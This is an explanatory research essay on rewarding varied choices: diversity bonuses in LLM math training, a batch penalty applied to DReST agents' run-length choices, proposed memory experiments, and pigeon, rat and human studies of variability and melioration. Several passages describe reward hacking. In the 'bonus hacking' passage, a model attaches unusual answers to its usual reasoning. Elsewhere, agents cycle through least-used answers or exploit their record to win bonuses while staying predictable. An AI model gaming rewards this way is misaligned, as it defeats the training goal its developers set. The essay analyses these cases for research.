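Language models trained to solve math problems tend to give less varied answers over time, because training concentrates on whichever answers have earned reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested two ways of counteracting this. Both depend on the model's answers in other episodes, but the model sees only the question, so it is memoryless in the sense used here.

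The first method counts how often the model has given each answer to a question over all of training. An answer given N times earns a bonus of 1/√N. The version that worked best subtracts a constant from this bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the model is rewarded for an answer it has given fewer than four times and penalized for one it has given more than four times.

In the second method, the model writes eight answers to the same question at once, and each answer loses one-eighth of a point for every other answer in the batch that matches it. This penalty does not depend on earlier episodes.

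The table shows the average number of different answers in a batch of eight.

| Reward | Solved questions | Unsolved questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
| With bonus for historically rare answers | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| With penalty for repeats in the batch | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

The historical bonus increased the number of different answers over the course of training more than the batch penalty did, but it barely changed the variety at any one time. Song and colleagues describe an extreme case that could produce this pattern, in which a model fills every batch slot with the answer it has given least often and switches to another as the counts change. It would earn large bonuses while being entirely predictable at each stage. The model has no access to the counts, but the updates to its weights can make its answers follow them.

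Both methods also improved accuracy in most comparisons. For example, a Llama model trained on the easier set of problems finished with 21.5 percent of its answers correct under the ordinary reward, 22.8 percent with the historical bonus and 23.8 percent with the batch penalty. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the penalty's advantage was fairly consistent when the models had 32 attempts at each problem.

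Song and colleagues guarded against what they call bonus hacking, where a model might collect the bonus by attaching an unusual answer to its usual reasoning. Their updates change how likely the model is to write a piece of reasoning but not how likely it is to give a particular answer after that reasoning. DReST can't use the same precaution if the model states its run length as its final answer, because the choice of run length is the behavior the reward is meant to change.

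#### Applying the batch penalty to run lengths

The batch penalty would suit DReST's purpose in one respect, because it can push an agent toward choosing long and short runs equally often. Suppose the two lengths are otherwise worth the same, and n copies of an agent each choose long with probability p. On average, a copy that chooses long loses (n − 1)/n × p, and one that chooses short loses (n − 1)/n × (1 − p). With eight copies and p = 0.7, the losses are 0.61 and 0.26, so training makes long runs less likely. The average update is zero at p = 0.5, which also minimizes the total penalty. The copies choose at the same time, so none of them can build up an imbalance and exploit it later.

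But this penalty alone would not prevent tracking in an agent with memory. Suppose each copy plays its own series, flips a coin in the first episode and alternates from then on. In any episode, about half the copies choose long, so they lose no more on average than copies that flip a coin every time. The penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages alternating.

Comparing copies with the same history would solve this problem. The designer could show eight copies the same record, such as "long, short, long", and penalize matching choices among them. Alternating copies would all choose short and lose 7/8 of a point each, while coin-flippers would lose half as much on average. An agent that sees its record would then do best by choosing at even odds, whatever the record contained. This holds for whole-series credit too, because a copy's earlier choices wouldn't affect its later penalties.

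If the designer overestimated the value of long runs, the agent would choose long more often, but its odds would be the same for every record unless the error was large enough to outweigh the penalty. The copies would also need to be unable to tell themselves apart. Otherwise, half of them could always choose long and the other half short. Training methods that sample several answers to one prompt, including the one Cullen and colleagues used for their language models, already produce the necessary comparisons.

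### The missing experiment with DReST

Thornley et al. and Cullen et al. trained only memoryless agents with DReST, so claims about how memory would affect a DReST agent are predictions from theory and from experiments with other rewards. Researchers could test these predictions directly by training four groups of agents in the same maze, varying whether the agents can see their earlier run lengths and whether credit is assigned within each episode or across the whole series.

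Of the two groups that see the record, the one with within-episode credit should keep choosing the less-used length. The one with undiscounted whole-series credit should first build up an imbalance by repeating one length, then choose the less-used length for higher reward, if training is good enough to find that strategy.

A discount factor between episodes, like the one in LaMer, would allow a more precise test. Call the factor γ, and suppose long is ahead by D runs. Taking a long run and then a short one, instead of a short run and then a long one, changes the discounted reward by

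(λ^(−D/2) − λ^(D/2)) × (γ/√λ − 1)

The first part is positive whenever long is ahead, so the sign depends on whether γ is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.95. An agent that sees the record does best by always taking the less-used length if γ is below the threshold, and by building up an imbalance first if γ is above it. The best strategy would therefore be to alternate at LaMer's default γ of 0.6, and even at 0.9. An experimenter could test this prediction by training agents on either side of the threshold.

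Counting long and short runs wouldn't be enough to measure the result. Over 32 episodes, there are 31 chances to switch between lengths. An agent that chooses by coin flip switches 15.5 times on average. An agent that always takes the less-used length, and flips a coin when the counts are equal, averages 23.5 switches. An agent that strictly alternates switches 31 times. An agent that takes one block of each length switches once. The first three would take about equal numbers of long and short runs.

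For a language model, the simplest form of memory is a conversation that includes its earlier choices. The model might already tend to alternate or repeat its choices before DReST training, so the experimenter would need to measure how often it switches before and after training.

The experimenter could then test the trained agent with invented records, such as five long runs in a row or five short ones, and repeat the test with the rewards removed from the agent's inputs.

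Finally, the experimenter could train agents without the record and give them access to it only afterward. This is closest to how people might use a DReST-trained language model, since its training prompts would omit its earlier choices but a long conversation would contain them. If such a model kept choosing at random, hiding the record during training might be enough. If it began to alternate, training would have to include records and reward the model for choosing with the same odds after each one.

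## Experiments with animals and people paid according to their past choices

Animals and people remember at least some of their recent choices, so experiments with them can show how learners with memory behave when reward depends on those choices. Psychologists have rewarded animals for varying their behavior since the 1960s. Calculations without a named source follow from the rules of each experiment.

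### Rewarding only new sequences

Under a lag schedule, a response earns food only if it differs from each of the last n responses, where n is the lag. If each response is a single choice between two keys, a lag of 2 can't be satisfied once the last two choices differ, because either key would repeat one of them. Experimenters therefore usually treat a sequence of choices as one response. A pigeon that pecks eight times on a left and a right key can produce 2⁸ = 256 different sequences.

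Page and Neuringer (1985) tested pigeons this way in *Variability Is an Operant*. (An operant is behavior controlled by its consequences.) In the first experiment, each sequence had to differ from the previous five, and a repeat led to a short timeout in the dark. The pigeons earned food on more than 90 percent of trials. A later experiment raised the lag, the number of previous sequences that each new one had to differ from, from 5 to 50. Nergaard and Holth (2020) report in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that the share of different sequences rose up to a lag of 25 and then fell slightly.

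Animals vary their behavior more when food comes irregularly, so the birds might have varied only because they sometimes missed food. To test this, Page and Neuringer replayed each bird's own pattern of rewards. If a bird had earned food on the first, fifth and eighth trials of a session with a lag of 50, it later got food on the first, fifth and eighth trials whatever it pecked. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) reports that the sequences became much more repetitive under this control, then varied again when the lag requirement returned.

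### Rotating when the record is short

A pigeon could satisfy a lag of 5 every time by rotating through six sequences, so a high success rate doesn't show that it chooses at random. At a lag of 50, it would need 51. A bird that chose each peck by coin flip would succeed on 82 percent of trials at that lag, or (255/256)⁵⁰. Page and Neuringer's pigeons behaved much like a random generator at a lag of 50, and they are unlikely to have remembered 50 sequences of eight pecks.

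The pigeons did better with longer sequences, which is further evidence that they pecked at random rather than from memory. Longer sequences should be harder for a bird that relies on memory but easier for one that pecks at random, because a chance repeat is less likely. With a lag of 3, choosing each peck by coin flip would succeed on 82 percent of trials with four pecks and 99 percent with eight.

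Armando Machado's frequency-dependent schedules are closer to DReST. Under these schedules, the more often a pigeon has made a choice, the less likely that choice is to earn food. When Machado (1992) applied this rule to single pecks, the pigeons learned to alternate strictly between left and right. A DReST agent that sees its record and receives only within-episode credit is also predicted to alternate strictly.

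Machado (1993) then applied the rule to overlapping groups of pecks. With groups of two, the birds repeated the pattern right, right, left, left, which produces all four possible pairs equally often. With groups of three, a fixed pattern needs at least eight pecks to produce every group equally often. The birds didn't learn one, and their pecking became roughly random. Budgerigars rewarded for varying their songs also rotated when they could, singing mainly two songs at a lag of 1 and three at a lag of 2.

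Animals don't always take full advantage of rewards that depend on just their previous choice. Bryant and Church (1974) gave rats food for 75 percent of switches between two levers and 25 percent of repeats. Always switching would have earned food on 75 percent of presses, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random, but the rats chose almost at random. Rats in this set-up tended to repeat their last choice, and the higher reward for switching seems to have roughly canceled that tendency. Different reward rates might have produced a different mix of switches and repeats.

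### Pauses between responses

In 1991 Neuringer tested the role of memory by making rats wait between lever presses. One group earned food for repeating left, left, right, right. The other earned it for any four-press sequence that differed from its previous five. Pauses of up to six seconds had little effect on the first group, but longer ones sharply reduced its success. The second group did better as the pauses lengthened to six seconds and still did well with pauses of up to 20 seconds.

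The results suggest that the rats needed to remember their last press to repeat a sequence but not to vary one. They don't show that forgetting made the rats choose at random, because the pauses could also have increased variation by interrupting bursts of presses on the same lever. Most of the improvement came from the first second of delay, which is too short for much forgetting if the other group could still repeat its sequence after six seconds.

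Pigeons showed a similar effect in an experiment by Morris (1987), where each sequence of four pecks had to differ from the previous two sequences. They succeeded on fewer than 32 percent of trials when they could peck freely, and on about 75 percent with a two-second pause after each peck. Choosing each peck by coin flip would have succeeded on 88 percent.

### Teaching people to be random

People asked to produce random sequences usually fail. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, tested whether they could learn to. Seven undergraduates each made 6,000 presses on two keys, in trials of 100, as randomly as they could. Statistical tests distinguished all seven students' sequences from the output of a computer's random number generator.

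The students then received feedback after each trial on five statistics, such as how often they had switched keys. After 166 to 483 trials with feedback, all had produced 60 trials in a row that the tests could not distinguish from the generator's. Four high-school students later did the same with ten statistics and stricter tests, after roughly 1,400 to 2,100 trials.

The high-school students first met a weaker standard in an unintended way. The feedback sorted scores into five classes, each holding a fifth of the random generator's scores. The highest and lowest classes had no outer limit, so students could fill them with scores more extreme than any the generator had produced. Neuringer added limits and a second statistical test, and the students learned to satisfy those too.

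This training may also have taught the students to track a record of their past trials. The feedback table showed how many of their trials had fallen into each class, and their task was to make the counts even. A student who had switched keys too often in earlier trials could deliberately switch less in the next one. The scores would then have the right distribution overall, even though each score depended on the table. None of the ten statistics tested for this. A better test is whether the counts on the screen predicted the next trial's score.

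Neuringer and Voss later compared random sequences with sequences that only look random. They taught students to produce numbers between 0 and 1 by a rule in which each number x is followed by 4x(1 − x). The sequence looks erratic, but anyone who remembers the last number can work out the next. When three students had to keep four such sequences going in turn, they followed the rule less accurately. Keeping four random sequences going did not hurt their performance, and at least two of the students came closer to random. This is better evidence that people can vary their choices without relying on memory of earlier ones, though the sample was very small.

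### Is variation itself rewarded?

Psychologists disagree about what these schedules teach. Neuringer argues that animals can learn to vary their behavior as a general skill and have some internal source of randomness. Critics argue that reward and its absence act on specific responses, and that variation is a by-product.

In an early objection, Barry Schwartz reported in 1982 that pigeons did not learn to vary their pecking sequences. To earn food, his birds had to peck a different sequence from their previous one and peck each key exactly four times. They succeeded on only 36 percent of trials. Page and Neuringer showed that requiring four pecks on each key was the problem. Only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences meet that requirement, and a simulation that pecked at random earned food on 29 percent of trials. Schwartz later accepted that reward could make pigeons respond almost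 randomly.

Researchers still disagree about how this happens. Machado and Tonneau argue that a schedule produces variation if it strengthens the weakest responses and weakens the strongest, without the animal having to learn a general tendency to be unpredictable. A sequence that a pigeon has just used stops earning food and becomes less likely, while one it hasn't used recently earns food and becomes more likely.

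Nergaard and Holth favor this kind of explanation and argue that replaying the pattern of rewards doesn't rule it out. A bird that keeps repeating one sequence stops earning food for it under a lag schedule, but can keep earning food for it indefinitely in the control condition. Food arrives equally often in both conditions, but how often a particular sequence goes unrewarded differs.

Neuringer and Jensen also list ways in which variation differs from other rewarded behavior. For example, delaying food makes animals worse at repeating a sequence but usually has little effect on how much they vary. Animals also vary less as food gets closer. In one experiment, rats had to produce four sufficiently varied sequences to earn each pellet. They became less variable as they approached the fourth, but remained much more variable than rats rewarded for repetition. Neuringer and Jensen attribute this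 to two separate effects, with rewards for variation increasing it overall and the approach of food making behavior more repetitive.

Defenders also point to how precisely animals and people can control their variation. Page and Neuringer's pigeons learned to vary their sequence of pecks when the keys were one color and repeat a sequence when the keys were another, and they switched when the experimenters swapped the colors. In another experiment, people drew rectangles on a screen for points. They learned to keep one of the rectangles' size, shape and location roughly constant while varying the other two, although many couldn't say what earned the points.

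Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) tested whether withholding food was enough to explain the variation. They rewarded rats for varied sequences, then switched without warning to rewarding only four left presses in a row. The rats became steadily more repetitive after the switch, whereas they should have become more variable if missing out on food alone made them vary.

These experiments make it unlikely that variation is just a general reaction to missing food. They are weaker evidence against Machado's explanation, which also predicts that animals will respond differently to different schedules. The two views differ on individual choices. After a sequence goes unrewarded, it should remain just as likely if the pigeon chooses at random, but become less likely for a while if the critics are right.

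Most published measures can't settle this because they combine choices over a whole session. The usual measure, the U-value, is an entropy score from 0 to 1 based on these session totals, so a pigeon that rotated through all 256 sequences in a fixed order would score 1. Nergaard and Holth therefore call for experiments that follow behavior from moment to moment.

### When variation no longer pays

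With replayed rewards, the pigeons still got food, but it no longer depended on variation, and they became repetitive. Their earlier behavior was therefore not a stable disposition in the sense used here. An agent trained with REINFORCE can also drift away from even odds if every choice starts to earn the same reward.

Some variation in behavior remains even when nothing requires it. Edward Wasserman and colleagues had pigeons perform a five-button sequence task 30,000 times over eight months. Neuroscience News' *Edge of Chaos* reports that the birds' favorite sequences kept changing.

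Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) trained some rats to repeat one sequence and others to vary their sequences, then withheld food for four sessions. The rats responded less and less, but the sequences they had used most often remained the most common. Both groups also produced slightly more of their rare sequences. The tendency to vary therefore continued without the reward, but only while the rats were still responding.

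Hunziker and colleagues (2002) found that people who had just practiced under rewards that required varied behavior also varied their behavior more under rewards that didn't require it. After a gap of three months, the earlier practice made only a small difference.

### When the better choice now is worse later

Lag schedules test whether learners use their memory to vary their behavior, while experiments on melioration test whether they notice how a choice affects later rewards. Melioration means shifting toward whichever option currently gives more reward, and an agent trained with within-episode credit learns to do the same.

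Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between A and B, and a is the share of the last ten choices that were A. A pays 10 − 6a points and B pays 8 − 6a. A always pays two points more than B, but each choice of A lowers each of the next ten payments by 0.6 points, for a total loss of six. Someone who always chooses A eventually gets four points per choice, while someone who always chooses B gets eight.

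In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) studied repeated choices that traded off current payments against later ones. People generally gave too little weight to the effect on later payments, and most did not settle on the choices that would have earned the most overall. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) found that people continued to choose poorly even when they received feedback on their overall performance.

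Changing how the choices appeared helped more. Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin (1996) found that people more often chose what was best in the long run when the trials came in groups of three, with a longer gap between groups. Gureckis and Love (2009) found that players in a game about farming on Mars were more likely to find the best long-term strategy when a display indicated how their earlier choices had changed the current situation.

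An agent that can see its DReST record has the same advantage as those players. The human results suggest that a learner may need more than memory to find the best long-term strategy.

### Memory limits in animals and artificial agents

Pigeons seem to peck randomly when the pattern they would need is too complex to remember. A designer can't rely on this with an artificial agent, whose memory may be much larger and more exact. An agent could satisfy a lag of 50 by counting from 0 to 255 in binary, choosing left for each 0 and right for each 1, and then starting again. It would need eight bits of memory to store the count, plus a way to keep its place within each sequence. It would succeed on every trial, while coin flips succeed on 82 percent, and its U-value would be 1.

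Making the record longer pushed pigeons toward random choice. It might not do the same to language models, which don't need to store a count internally if their earlier choices are still in the conversation.

Tests for tracking are also easier to interpret with artificial agents, because experimenters can turn off their learning before the test. A pigeon keeps learning during the test, so it is hard to tell whether a change in its behavior comes from remembering its last choice or from learning that the choice is no longer rewarded.

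An experimenter could repeat Machado's experiments with artificial agents that see only their last few pecks. When reward depends on groups of three pecks, an agent needs to see its last three to follow a fixed pattern that produces all eight possible groups equally often. An agent that sees only its last two can do this only by choosing at random. Training one agent of each kind would show whether limiting memory is enough to make an agent choose at random instead of following a fixed pattern.
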